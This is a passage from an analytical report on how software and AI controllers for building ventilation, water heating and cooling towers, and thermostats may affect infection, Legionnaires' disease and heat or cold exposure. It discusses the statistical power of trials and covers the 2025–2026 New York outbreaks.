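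A carbon dioxide reading is the same whether or not an occupant is infectious. A filter that removes virus particles leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the reading can overstate the risk in a well-filtered room. *The Selective Detection of Individual Respiratory Droplets in Air* points out that conventional particle sensors cannot distinguish respiratory droplets from other fine particles, such as those that drift in from outdoors.

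Building materials and furniture release formaldehyde day and night. In an empty office with its dampers closed, carbon dioxide falls towards the outdoor level while formaldehyde accumulates, and the first people to arrive breathe it. *Latest Trends in Pollutant Accumulations at Threatening Levels in Energy-Efficient Residential Buildings* (Niculita-Hirzel, 2022), a review, reports that most indoor pollutants, including radon (covered in its own section), build up when outdoor air replaces less than half of a home's air volume per hour. Flushing the rooms with outdoor air before people arrive would remove much of the formaldehyde, but a controller that responds only to carbon dioxide would not do this.

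### The Wells–Riley equation

The standard formula for airborne infection came out of a study of a measles outbreak by Riley and colleagues. It gives the probability P that a susceptible person in a room becomes infected:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is the volume of air the susceptible person breathes per hour, t is the number of hours spent in the room, and Q is the flow of outdoor air in cubic metres per hour. The unit of dose is the quantum. *Calculating the potential for within-flight transmission of influenza A (H1N1)* explains that William Wells defined it in 1934 as the dose that infects 63% of the susceptible people exposed to it. The 63% is 1 − 1/e, the probability of at least one event when the average number is one.

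The exponent is the average number of quanta a person inhales. Infectious people release Iq quanta per hour. Dividing that rate by Q gives the steady concentration, and multiplying the concentration by pt gives the number inhaled.

For example, one infectious person in an office gives off 5 quanta per hour (an assumed figure). A colleague breathes 0.5 cubic metres per hour for 8 hours, and the outdoor airflow is 1,000 cubic metres per hour, or about 10 L/s per person for 28 people. The colleague's average dose is 5 × 0.5 × 8 / 1,000 = 0.02 quanta, which gives a 2% risk of infection. Halving the airflow doubles the dose to 0.04 and raises the risk to just under 4%. The risk doesn't quite double because doubling the dose squares the chance of escaping infection, from 0.98 to 0.96. At higher risks, the increase falls further short of double, so a 50% risk becomes 75%.

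*Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission*, a review of hospital ventilation, notes that the formula assumes well-mixed air and a steady concentration of virus. But someone at the desk next to an infected person inhales more virus than someone across the room, and a one-hour meeting may end before the concentration levels off. The basic formula also has no separate term for filtration, settling or the death of the virus. If these remove as much virus as ventilation does, halving the outdoor air cuts total removal by only a quarter, and the 2% risk rises to 2.7%.

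Demand-controlled ventilation usually reduces airflow because people have left. A half-empty office is about half as likely to contain an infectious person, but with half the air, anyone who is infectious gives each colleague twice the dose. These effects roughly cancel, so average risk stays about the same as when the office was full, whereas constant airflow would have halved it. The main danger is a wrong estimate of occupancy. If the software supplies air for five people to a room with twenty, each gets a quarter of the intended amount.

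People also catch infections at home, on buses and in shops. If a tenth of an office worker's infections come from the office air, doubling those infections raises the worker's total by 10%, the excess used in the earlier calculations.

### Sick leave in offices

The best-known office study suggests a much larger effect. *Risk of Sick Leave Associated with Outdoor Air Supply Rate* (Milton, Glencross and Walters, 2000) analysed the 1994 sick leave of 3,720 hourly workers in 40 Polaroid buildings in Massachusetts. Among about 600 office workers, short-term sick leave was 1.53 times as high in areas with about 12 L/s of outdoor air per person as in areas with about 24 L/s (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.92). This amounted to 1.2 to 1.9 extra days off per year for the workers with less air.

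The researchers adjusted for age, sex, crowding and other absences, and checked whether shift, ethnicity and seniority mattered. They did not adjust for smoking or having small children, either of which could differ between work areas. One industrial hygienist rated the ventilation of each floor without seeing the sick-leave figures, though he knew which areas had produced complaints. In the wider analysis of all workers, crowded areas had about half as much total sick leave as others, whereas airborne infection would be expected to increase sick leave in crowded areas.

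The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the Wells–Riley equation. If halving ventilation doubles the infections caught at work, a 53% rise in all short-term sick leave means that office air already caused about half of such leave in the well-ventilated areas. That share seems too high, so confounding probably accounts for part of the association.

Even a smaller effect could matter economically. Milton and colleagues estimated that the extra sick leave costs $480 per employee per year, while the extra ventilation would cost about $80. Scoring a controller only on energy would include the cost of ventilation but omit the cost of sick leave.

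A team that included Milton and Walters followed this up with an experiment, *A study of indoor carbon dioxide levels and sick leave* (Myatt, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2002). They periodically changed the outdoor air supply in two buildings with 294 hourly workers and found no association with sick leave. However, carbon dioxide stayed very low throughout, so the experiment could not show what happens when ventilation is poor.

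*A longitudinal study of ventilation rates in California office buildings* (2015) also found no significant relationship between ventilation and illness. It followed 16 office spaces for a year, but few occupants answered the surveys, and most spaces had between 16 and 42 L/s per person, far above the state minimum of 7. The two null results are weak evidence about a controller that cuts ventilation below 10 L/s per person, although they make the large effect Milton found at higher flows less convincing.

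### Absence and infection in schools

Schools have more people per room and often much less ventilation. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared 316 classrooms with mechanical ventilation and 10,125 without it in Italy's Marche region, from September 2021 to January 2022. The researchers counted 4.9 COVID-19 cases per 1,000 students in the ventilated classrooms and 15.3 in the others. After subtracting the presumed first case in each classroom, they estimated that ventilation cut the risk of infection by at least 74%, and that each additional L/s of air per person cut it by 12–15%.

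These figures have two weaknesses. The schools had applied for funding to install the equipment, so they may have been more careful in other ways. The ventilated classrooms also had only 31 cases. The researchers counted a case only if it belonged to a cluster of at least two in a classroom until December, or at least three from January, so the 31 cases came from at most 13 clusters.

The counting rule can also exaggerate the benefit. If ventilation halves the chance that a classmate catches the virus, it cuts the chance of two further cases to about a quarter. The ratio of cases in ventilated to unventilated classrooms was 0.45 in the autumn and 0.23 in January, which is close to 0.45 squared (0.20). Buonanno and colleagues take the lower January ratio as a sign that ventilation protects more when the virus is widespread, but the stricter definition could have produced most of the difference.

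*School district-wide renovations, indoor environmental quality, and illness absence* (Haverinen-Shaughnessy, Clinchard and colleagues, May 2026) is an American study with a much longer follow-up. It used seven years of records on 45,428 students in a district that renovated 45 schools. Absence for respiratory illness was 1.34 times as high before renovation as after. Higher ventilation was associated with fewer such absences, with a rate ratio of 0.94, presumably for each extra L/s per person.

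The renovations came with more frequent cleaning, and the pandemic changed how parents reported illness. Adding the measurements of air and cleanliness to the model barely changed the estimated effect of renovation on respiratory absence, so ventilation may explain little of it. According to the paper's summary, over a third of respiratory absences could be avoided, but the main estimate is 25%, rising to 44% when the two pandemic school years are excluded. Total absence was 3% lower before the renovations than after. Since 54% of absences had no recorded reason, some of the apparent improvement in respiratory absence could come from changes in what parents told the school.

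Smaller studies have had mixed results. *The Adverse Associations of Classrooms' Indoor Air Quality and Thermal Comfort Conditions* estimated that illness absence was 3% higher for each additional 100 ppm of carbon dioxide in the heating season, but found no association in the rest of the year. In a school for students with disabilities, *Ventilation during COVID-19 in a school* found more COVID-19 cases in rooms that spent longer above 1,000 ppm, but no significant correlation between cases and the air change rate. Carbon dioxide levels also depend on how many people use a room and for how long, which may explain why the two measures gave different results.

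*Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 publications and concluded that ventilation and filtration reduce the risk of infection. Only five of the publications were intervention studies. According to the review, modelled effects tended to be larger than measured ones because the models used idealized assumptions.

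The evidence makes it likely that very low ventilation increases the spread of infection, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of several. Airflow records alone are therefore not enough to calculate the harm or benefit of a new controller.

### Controllers that bring in more air

AI control could also reduce infections. Many classrooms in the American district had too little ventilation before the renovations, and some still did afterwards. In such a room, a controller that held carbon dioxide at 800 ppm would bring in more air than the old system.

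In *A ventilation intervention study in classrooms to improve indoor air quality*, a purpose-built device automatically held carbon dioxide at preset levels of 800 and 1,200 ppm in 12 Dutch classrooms. The high airflows in the Californian offices came partly from economizers, controls that cool a building with outdoor air in mild weather, which saves energy and also supplies fresh air. Volent and Vangilder report that the AI pilot resolved earlier comfort problems in the two buildings, including inadequate airflow.

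These measurements cover air and comfort but not illnesses. So far, only models support the claim that smarter control reduces infections. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) models an office with five ventilation settings, from 1 to 20 air changes per hour. It adds the cost of ventilation to the cost of the expected infections, and estimates whether counting the occupants would improve the manager's choice of setting enough to pay for the sensors. A controller scored on that total could improve its score by increasing ventilation in a crowded room. *Operator learning for energy-efficient building ventilation control with computational fluid dynamics simulation* (2025) avoids the assumption that air is well mixed by using a fast learned model of how air moves through a real classroom.

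Outdoor air isn't always clean either. Niculita-Hirzel cites studies that link high air exchange near heavy traffic to worse respiratory health. A controller that closed the dampers at rush hour and opened them later might help the occupants, provided nobody infectious was in the room while the dampers were closed.

### Why 200 people can count as 40

Finding out which of these possibilities is true would require counting illnesses in many buildings. Counts of infections are noisier than the earlier formulas assume, because those formulas treat each case as independent. One person with influenza can infect five colleagues, while the next building may have no cases all winter. People in the same building also share air, an employer and sick-leave rules.

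Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variation between people that comes from differences between buildings. If each building has m people, a trial needs more participants by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 people per building and a correlation between occupants' outcomes of ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The trial therefore needs about five times as many people as one that randomizes individuals, because 200 occupants provide only as much information as 40 unrelated people. Doubling the occupants to 400 raises that number to about 45, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 50, however many people the building holds.

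If half of all workers catch an infection in an average winter, a correlation of 0.02 means that the true proportion varies between buildings with a standard deviation of only 7 percentage points, so most buildings lie between 43% and 57%. For the rare harm in apartment blocks discussed at the start, the correlation was far smaller, and clustering increased the required sample by only about 12%.

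The American school study's student-level model accounted for the relationship between one student's records in different years, but treated students in the same school as independent apart from the factors it adjusted for. This gave a narrow confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.40 for the effect of renovation. When Haverinen-Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed daily absence rates with the school as the unit, they found no significant effect of renovation on any kind of absence, which they attribute to lower statistical power. The lower power is probably realistic, because the district renovated 45 whole schools, so the study's 45,428 students were not independent observations of the effect.

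Contagion can also enlarge the effect of reduced ventilation. Suppose each infected worker passes the illness to an average of 0.2 others in the building. One person who arrives infected then leads to 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on, or 0.25 further cases. If reduced ventilation doubles the average to 0.4, the total becomes 0.67, or 2.7 times as many. Some of these people will also infect their families, who are not included in a count of office workers.

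### A trial that randomizes buildings

A trial could randomly assign half of a large set of offices to an AI controller, leave the others on their existing controls, and count respiratory sick leave over a winter. If half the workers normally take at least one such absence, 10% more infections would raise the proportion to 53.3% rather than 55%, because some people would fall ill twice. Detecting this with the usual 80% power requires about 3,500 people per arm if their absences are independent. Absences within a building are correlated, and the resulting design effect raises that to 17,400 per arm, or 87 buildings of 200 people.

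That is feasible for a government or a large property company, mainly because respiratory infections are common. The 10% figure is generous, though, because it assumes the controller halves the ventilation. If it cut ventilation by a fifth, infections caught in the office would rise by 25%. Assuming a tenth of all infections are caught there, the total would rise by 2.5%, and the trial would need more than 1,300 buildings per arm.

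Having each building use both controllers in turn would reduce these numbers, because lasting differences between buildings would cancel out. A Los Angeles trial of air cleaners, *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial*, used this design in 350 classrooms, which swapped equipment after a school year. For infections, each turn would have to last weeks, and the analysis would have to exclude its first days, as with the alternating cooling controllers. An outbreak in one turn also leaves many people immune in the next, so some buildings should start with one controller and some with the other.

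The trial would have to record the actual outdoor airflow in every building. Otherwise a null result could mean that the two controllers supplied similar amounts of air, or that both supplied so much that the difference did not matter. People who don't know which controller is running would also have to record the reason for each absence, using the same method in both arms.

Recent school trials mostly avoid these demands by measuring the air. *Evaluating air cleaner effectiveness in schools* (Janssen, Linde and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial that randomized air cleaners across 180 classrooms in 29 schools and measures particles and microbes. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian pilot that repeatedly switched purifiers on and off in random order and measured particles.

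Even a proxy closer to infection, such as viruses in the air, can be noisy. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, a secondary analysis of a randomized trial, tested 532 air samples for viruses. Purifiers halved the estimated odds of high viral exposure, but the confidence interval ranged from a 92% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

Ventilation settings controlled by software are easier to randomize than air cleaners, because nobody has to deliver a machine to each room. A vendor whose controller already runs in thousands of offices could use an ordinary update to assign each building at random to one of two minimum outdoor airflow rates, both within the ventilation code. Obtaining the sick-leave records, which belong to the tenants' employers, would be harder.

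## Water systems and Legionnaires' disease

Doctors can sometimes tell in which building a patient caught Legionnaires' disease, which they can rarely do for influenza. The *Legionella* bacteria that cause this severe pneumonia live in water, so a laboratory can compare bacteria from a patient's lungs with those from a particular shower or cooling tower. About one patient in ten dies, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cited in *Dozens of New York cooling towers test positive for Legionnaires’ bacteria* (Christensen, 2026). Software that runs water heaters and cooling towers can make the water more or less suitable for the bacteria.

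### How the bacteria grow and reach the lungs

*Legionella* bacteria are common in water, usually in small numbers. They multiply at roughly 25 to 45 °C, especially where water stands still and its disinfectant has decayed. They die within minutes at 60 °C but can survive for hours at 50 °C. People catch Legionnaires' disease by inhaling fine droplets from a contaminated shower, hot tub or cooling tower, not from each other. Symptoms usually begin two days to two weeks after exposure, according to CDC figures in WTOP News' *Guggenheim Museum among NYC buildings that tested positive for Legionnaires’* (2026).

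A hot-water tank loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a room at 20 °C, turning the tank down from 60 to 50 °C reduces that difference from 40 to 30 degrees, which cuts the heat loss by a quarter. The lower setting also lets bacteria survive much longer, and the water can cool further in the pipes to temperatures at which they multiply.

Large buildings pump hot water around a loop to keep it hot near every tap. Stopping the pump at night saves energy, but the water cools into the range where *Legionella* grows. Flushing little-used taps replaces stale water with fresh water that contains disinfectant, so flushing less to save water leaves stale water in the pipes.

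The biology of *Legionella* is well established, but the effect of saving energy or water on illness is much less certain. The National Academies' *Management of Legionella in Water Systems* (2020) describes two unrelated people who appeared to catch Legionnaires' disease at home, where solar heaters had not heated the water enough. According to the report, saving water also slows the flow in pipes and so probably makes growth more likely. Two cases are too few to estimate how many more people would fall ill if a million homes kept their tanks cooler.

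### Software for water heaters and cooling towers

Learning software for water heaters dates back at least to *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015). Heating water uses more than 10% of household energy in many countries, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Control of Hot Water Systems* (2018). A tank can store heat from hours when electricity is cheap. In *Trajectory tracking with an aggregation of domestic hot water heaters* (2018), predictive control decided how much power a group of home heaters should draw, and reinforcement learning divided it among them. The developers demonstrated the system in a commercial scheme that shifts household electricity use, but left handling possible temperature violations to future work. At least some designers know about Legionella, since *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump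 water heaters* (2025), a field study, cites the National Academies' report on the bacteria.

Setting a fixed minimum temperature, or regularly holding the water at 60 °C for a period, would remove much of the danger in the tank. A controller could also reduce the risk by scheduling these heating periods reliably and warning the owner when one fails.

Heat cannot protect a cooling tower in the same way, because the tower has to cool the water. Operators rely on biocide, cleaning and tests instead. Fans draw air through the warm spray, and some droplets escape with it. BCOOLER, the learning controller described earlier, kept its tower water colder on average, which should slow Legionella growth. But it also set how many towers ran, and an idle tower can hold warm, still water that becomes mist when the fans restart. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been shown to be linked to illness.

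No health department or researcher appears to have publicly traced an outbreak to an AI controller, though investigators may not have looked for such a link. In the Harlem outbreak described below, they reviewed records of water quality and *Legionella* tests, but their published report does not mention control software.

### When doctors diagnose one case in ten

The reported US rate rose from 0.91 cases per 100,000 people in 2007 to 3.04 in 2018, according to the National Academies. Europe's rose from 1.0 in 2011 to 2.19 in 2018. According to CDC's *Legionellosis Surveillance and Trends*, the US rate peaked in 2018, fell in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and rebounded in 2021.

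The true rates are probably far higher. The National Academies' *Stronger Policies Needed to Protect the Public From Legionnaires’ Disease* (2019) puts the US total at 52,000 to 70,000 cases a year, about ten times the number reported. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of reporting in the Belgian region of Wallonia, cites a European estimate of 103 cases per million people a year, compared with 12.4 per million reported in 2010. That estimate assumes that *Legionella* causes 4% of pneumonias, so its accuracy depends on that percentage.

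Doctors cannot distinguish Legionnaires' disease from other pneumonias without a specific test. *Evaluation of the national surveillance of Legionnaires' disease in Norway, 2008-2017* notes that if a patient recovers on antibiotics that also work against *Legionella*, doctors may never identify the cause. The usual test is a urine test that detects only serogroup 1, one common type of the bacteria.

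If doctors diagnose a fraction d of cases, the recorded base rate falls from b to db, and the exposure time needed to detect an excess is divided by d. Suppose the true rate is 30 cases per 100,000 person-years and a study follows 500,000 people in buildings with an AI controller and 500,000 in buildings without one. The power formula given earlier then implies these waits:

| Relative excess | If doctors diagnose every case | If they diagnose one in ten |
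|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 110 years |

The comparison assumes that doctors diagnose the same share of cases in both groups. If doctors near the AI-controlled buildings test more often and diagnose 11% of cases instead of 10%, a harmless controller will appear to cause 10% more cases.

Missed cases also delay the discovery of a local outbreak. Suppose a contaminated tower makes two people ill each day and a health department notices after eight reports. If every case is diagnosed, the department notices after 4 days and 8 illnesses, but if only one in ten is diagnosed, it takes 40 days and 80 illnesses. Incubation and laboratory delays would add days and illnesses in either case.

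### Central Harlem in the summer of 2025

New York City's health department analyses disease reports every day for unusual numbers of cases in one area over a short time. On Friday 25 July 2025, this analysis flagged eight positive urine tests from patients who all lived within a 1 km radius in Central Harlem. Staff confirmed five of the eight as cases within hours and opened an investigation (McGibbon, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Outbreak of Legionnaires’ Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem*). The final count was 118 confirmed cases, 92 hospitalisations and seven deaths.

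The city had required owners to register cooling towers since an earlier outbreak in 2015. Its registry listed 42 tower systems at 32 buildings in the affected area. Staff who knew of a new building nearby suspected it also had a tower, and they found an unregistered 43rd system at a construction site. They had sampled all 43 by 28 July.

The laboratory used two kinds of test. Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) detects the bacteria's DNA within 24 to 48 hours, but it cannot distinguish live bacteria from dead ones. A culture grows the live bacteria, which takes up to two weeks, according to acting health commissioner Morse's (2025) testimony, *Legionnaires’ Disease, Cooling Tower Inspections, and Keeping New Yorkers Safe*.

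Eleven towers tested positive by PCR and 12 by culture, but only eight were positive on both. The city ordered the owners of the PCR-positive towers to start treatment within 24 hours, and they had increased the biocide by 1 August. That first order did not cover the four towers positive only by culture. Owners of all the culture-positive towers had finished a full cleaning by 15 August. The last patient's symptoms began on 9 August, and the city declared the outbreak over on 29 August.

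### Matching patients to towers

The laboratory needed live bacteria from patients to compare genomes, and a urine test does not provide them. The city typically receives cultures for only 6–9% of reported cases, according to the NYC Health Department's *New York City Health Department Closes Investigation of Central Harlem Legionnaires’ Disease* (2025). During the outbreak, investigators asked doctors for more cultures, and nearby hospitals added reminders to patients' electronic records. The laboratory still obtained bacteria from only eight of the 118 patients.

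Whole-genome sequencing reads almost all of a bacterium's DNA, and bacteria whose DNA differs very little probably share a recent ancestor. The bacteria from all eight patients were closely related to samples from two towers about 100 metres apart, one at the construction site and the other at Harlem Hospital.

The construction site had missed required *Legionella* tests and had serious monitoring lapses. The hospital had met the city's monitoring and testing rules, although its disinfectant fell below target for two readings in a row three times in June and July. Its tower had tested negative in March and June. Hong (2026), in *Health dept. says DNA helped track summer Legionnaires’ outbreaks to Guggenheim, college*, adds that the news site Gothamist found the hospital had not followed its own protocols.

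The construction site's tower had far more *Legionella*, but McGibbon and colleagues could not conclude that either tower alone was the source. Nobody knows how many bacteria it takes to infect a person, and the investigators did not clearly understand how the air had moved.

Eight patients were still strong evidence that cooling-tower mist from that block had made people ill. If, for illustration, one in ten unrelated patients in the city carried bacteria this similar, the chance that eight independent patients would all carry them by coincidence would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. By contrast, detecting a 10% excess of an illness that can't be matched to its source this way requires about 1,650 cases in the comparison group alone.

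A match is stronger evidence when the strain is rare. Bacteria from the same broad genetic group had caused tower outbreaks in New York in 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2022. If half of all unrelated patients carried a matching strain, the chance of eight patients all matching by coincidence would be one in 256. No bacteria from the other 110 patients were sequenced, so only place and time connect them to the towers.

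A genetic match connects a patient to a tower, not to the tower's software. To blame an AI controller, investigators would also have to show that the bacteria would not have grown under the old settings. A log might show that the software had shut off a pump for ten days before the outbreak, which would be good evidence. If the software had merely kept the water one degree warmer, they would be back to comparing many towers with and without it, because ordinary towers become contaminated too. (What a court would accept as proof is a separate question.)

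### New rules, and another outbreak

Before the Harlem outbreak, owners had to test their towers for *Legionella* every 90 days. Since 8 May 2026 they have had to test every 31 days while a tower is running, according to the NYC Health Department's *New Legionella Testing Regulations for Cooling Towers Go Into Effect Citywide* (2026). The city also raised fines and budgeted another $13 million, partly to increase its inspectors to 56 for the roughly 4,000 buildings with registered towers. A state law signed in August 2026 requires owners to certify that they have inspected, tested and cleaned their towers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Strengthens Law on Inspections of Cooling Towers in City* (2026).

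Even monthly tests can miss growth. Morse told the city council that a new tower at one of the health department's clinics tested negative when workers installed it in June 2025 but contained live *Legionella* in July.

Less than two months after the new rule took effect, the Upper East Side had an outbreak with 94 cases and 11 deaths. According to the NYC Health Department, more than 90% of patients fell ill before 7 July, five days after the investigation began. Given the incubation time, many of them must have inhaled the bacteria before anyone knew of an outbreak. The department's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Sweeping New Measures to Strengthen New York City’s Response* (2026) reports that 81% of towers citywide complied with monthly testing in late August. Investigators had again found unregistered towers, so the city plans to link its tower registry with building permits.

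The city found live *Legionella* in cooling towers at 56 Upper East Side buildings. Genome matching narrowed these to eight, but the city did not name the eight until December 2026, about five months after the outbreak began.

### Why single cases stay untraced

Recognized outbreaks account for only 4% of US cases, according to the National Academies. The rest are mostly sporadic, meaning nobody has connected them with another case. The patient may have inhaled mist in dozens of places over the previous two weeks, and a urine test provides no bacteria to compare with samples from those places. Even determined searches usually fail to identify the source. The National Academies describe a Dutch programme that made 1,484 source investigations for 1,991 patients between 2002 and 2012. Investigators found *Legionella* at about a quarter of the suspected sources, but matched only 41 patients to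 a source.

New York evaluates a building's plumbing when two cases occur at the same address within 12 months. At the reported US rate of about 3 per 100,000, the expected number of reported cases in a building with 500 residents is 0.015 a year. If a water-heating controller raised that tenfold, to 0.15, the chance of two or more reports in a year would be about 1% (1 − e^(−0.15) × 1.15). The rule would therefore almost always miss a badly run hot-water system in a building of that size, and it could hardly ever apply to a home with one occupant.

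The Alliance to Prevent Legionnaires' Disease, an advocacy group, says the city focuses too narrowly on cooling towers. Tests it commissioned during the Upper East Side outbreak found *Legionella* in 17% of 109 water samples from places such as sinks and outdoor taps, according to its *Legionella present in nearly 20% of water samples, new test results found* (2026). The later genetic matches support the city's view that towers caused that outbreak. The group's complaint is more persuasive for sporadic cases, some of which probably come from household plumbing.

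### Temperature logs, cultures and case reports

| Monitor | Speed | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature log | Minutes | Very low where the controller already has a sensor | Stale water away from the sensor; whether any bacteria are present |
| Culture test | Up to two weeks | A visit and laboratory work for each sample | Growth between tests and in places nobody sampled |
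| Case report | Days to weeks after infection | Little for the building's owner, but tracing is expensive: Harlem took over 500 laboratory tests | About nine cases in ten, and the source of most others |

In a cooling tower, disinfectant readings are more informative than temperature. Harlem Hospital's disinfectant readings were low before or around the time people were becoming ill. Culturing samples is a more direct test for *Legionella*, but it can also miss the bacteria. Only one of the two culture methods used on the hospital's tower found *Legionella*.

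Culture tests require far less data than case reports to compare AI control with ordinary control. In Harlem, 12 of 43 towers (28%) were culture-positive. If an AI controller raised that share by half, to 42%, one round of tests on about 180 towers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 50% rise in reported illness would take about 2.6 million person-years per group. The Harlem share comes from an outbreak area in July, and if only 5% of towers were normally positive, detecting the same relative increase would require nearly 1,500 towers per group. That is still feasible in a city the size of New York. But in most of the Upper East Side buildings with live bacteria, the bacteria did not genetically match any patient's, so a 50% rise in contaminated towers would not necessarily mean 50% more illness.

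## Thermostats adjusted remotely in extreme heat and cold

Utilities and thermostat companies often change home temperatures remotely in extreme weather. About four million US households take part in such programmes, according to Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, which summarises market research done with a vendor. It is hard to tell whether these changes harm people, because doctors often record deaths caused by hot or cold homes as heart or lung disease, and no laboratory test can match such a death to its source, as one sometimes can for Legionnaires' disease.

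### How a remote event works

Air conditioners cause much of the peak in electricity demand on summer afternoons. A central unit might draw 3 kilowatts, so cutting that by a third in 10,000 homes saves 10 megawatts, as Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty calculate in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (2026). They describe a programme at the Sacramento Municipal Utility District in California with more than 30,000 participants. The utility can adjust participants' thermostats during up to 15 events between June and September, each lasting up to four hours.

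During an event, the thermostat manufacturers use their own algorithms to raise the setpoint in each home. The air conditioner stays off until the home has warmed to the new setpoint, then runs again to hold it there. Some programmes cool the home beforehand. Residents in Sacramento can always override the change.

The energy saving is largest in the first hour and shrinks as air conditioners restart and residents override the remote adjustment. The utility staggers the start times to even out the saving. For one event in 2025, it sorted customers by their past savings, and those who had saved energy in every hour of earlier events stayed eligible for the full length. This makes sense for the grid, but a resident too ill or confused to touch the thermostat would also show steady savings and qualify for the longest events.

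### Comfort as a limit or as a price

Learning controllers for homes trade comfort against cost all year, not just during events. A designer can treat comfort as a fixed limit, so that the software minimises energy use while keeping the temperature within bounds. Or the designer can give discomfort a price w, so that the software minimises

energy use + w × (degrees outside the bounds × hours).

The quantity in brackets is in Kelvin-hours. A room that is 2 °C too cold for three hours accumulates six.

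Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed temperature limits with a penalty for leaving the comfort range. They tested both in one simulated house in Brussels, using reinforcement learning and model predictive control. When the penalty was very low, the optimal plan was not to heat at all, and violations reached 2,390 kelvin-hours in a 14-day test, an average of about 7 °C outside the bounds. Compared with the highest penalty in the main range, fixed limits reduced violations by 11–43% but used 7% more energy with predictive control and about 30% more with reinforcement learning.

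Every controller with a fixed temperature limit still broke it, by 4 to 13 Kelvin-hours on average. The simulated house had no cooling and could start a test outside the bounds, so no software could have stayed within them the whole time. The researchers had to implement the limit as a very large penalty for breaking it.

Choosing the penalty per kelvin-hour is therefore a judgement about the people in the house, and designers seem to make it rather casually. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward designs with weights chosen by trial. Kelvin-hours are also a crude measure of health risk. Six hours at 1 °C too warm carry the same penalty as one hour at 6 °C too warm, although the second is probably more dangerous for a frail person.

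Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, propose a compromise in which the user sets a budget for temperature violations, measured in Kelvin-hours. After each step, the controller adds the step's allowance to a running balance and subtracts the violation that occurred. It can relax the temperature bounds when the balance is positive and must tighten them when it is negative. With 15-minute steps, a budget of 0.02 Kelvin-hours per step permits an average violation of 0.08 °C.

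An acceptable average can still include a bad night, because the controller can carry unused budget from mild weather into cold weather. A separate cap on how far the temperature bounds can move, for example 1 °C, limits this. For a vulnerable resident, the cap probably matters more than the budget.

### Guarantees in simulation and results in real homes

Shi and Jones tested their controller in an occupied home for three six-day periods. Average violations were 0.0145, 0.0278 and 0.0284 Kelvin-hours per step, against budgets of 0.015, 0.030 and 0.050. This is good evidence that the method can stay within a budget in ordinary heating weather, but it comes from one home between March and May.

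The strongest guarantee comes from a simulation. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained a controller for eight small houses in Morocco and certified that it would keep them between 20 and 26 °C. The certificate relies on a safety buffer of about 1 °C, their estimate from simulated data of how far the temperature could stray in situations close to those already simulated. If every simulated temperature stays at least that far inside the limits, temperatures in those similar situations should stay inside them too.

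The paper reports only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is weaker than its theorem requires. The simulation also used weather from a typical year, so the certificate gives little assurance about a record heat wave. The researchers had to give comfort 99% of the weight in the reward to obtain the certificate. Two controllers trained without that emphasis left at least one zone outside the temperature range for 15.4% and 37.8% of the time, although a simple rule-based controller did worse, at 46.6%.

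Field tests of learning controllers in homes are rare. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier tests total just 43 days. In the paper's own month-long test in an Indiana house, some of the apparent savings came from keeping the rooms colder. The house averaged 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat, 19.1 °C under predictive control and 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning appeared to save 20.9% of heating energy after adjustment for the weather, but only 8.0% after adjustment for the colder rooms as well. For predictive control, the figures were 18.1% and 11.3%.

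On one cold day, the learning controller kept the house 1–2 °C below the temperatures the occupants had requested. They reported discomfort three times during the month. In two of those cases the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time, so people can be cold even when a controller meets their stated preferences.

### How much warmer homes get

The best evidence on temperature comes from a randomised trial in Ontario. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,133 homes with ecobee thermostats. In August 2019, ecobee encouraged 1,319 of these households, chosen at random, to switch on a feature that raises the setpoint by 1–4 °F (0.6–2.2 °C) when electricity is expensive. The feature cut the air conditioner's running time at peak hours by 88%, but the average gap between the actual and preferred temperature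 grew by 0.20–0.25 °F (about 0.1 °C).

Most households noticed nothing because they were out. The extra discomfort was concentrated in homes where people are usually in during the day, presumably including many retired and chronically ill people. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the most vulnerable residents experienced.

Rooms also warm at different rates. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) measured how long rooms took to warm by 2 °F (1.1 °C) without cooling. One room stayed within that limit for an entire eight-hour event, while another exceeded it after about 15 minutes. A thermostat in the hall may show a safe temperature while someone is in a much hotter bedroom.

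### What an override shows

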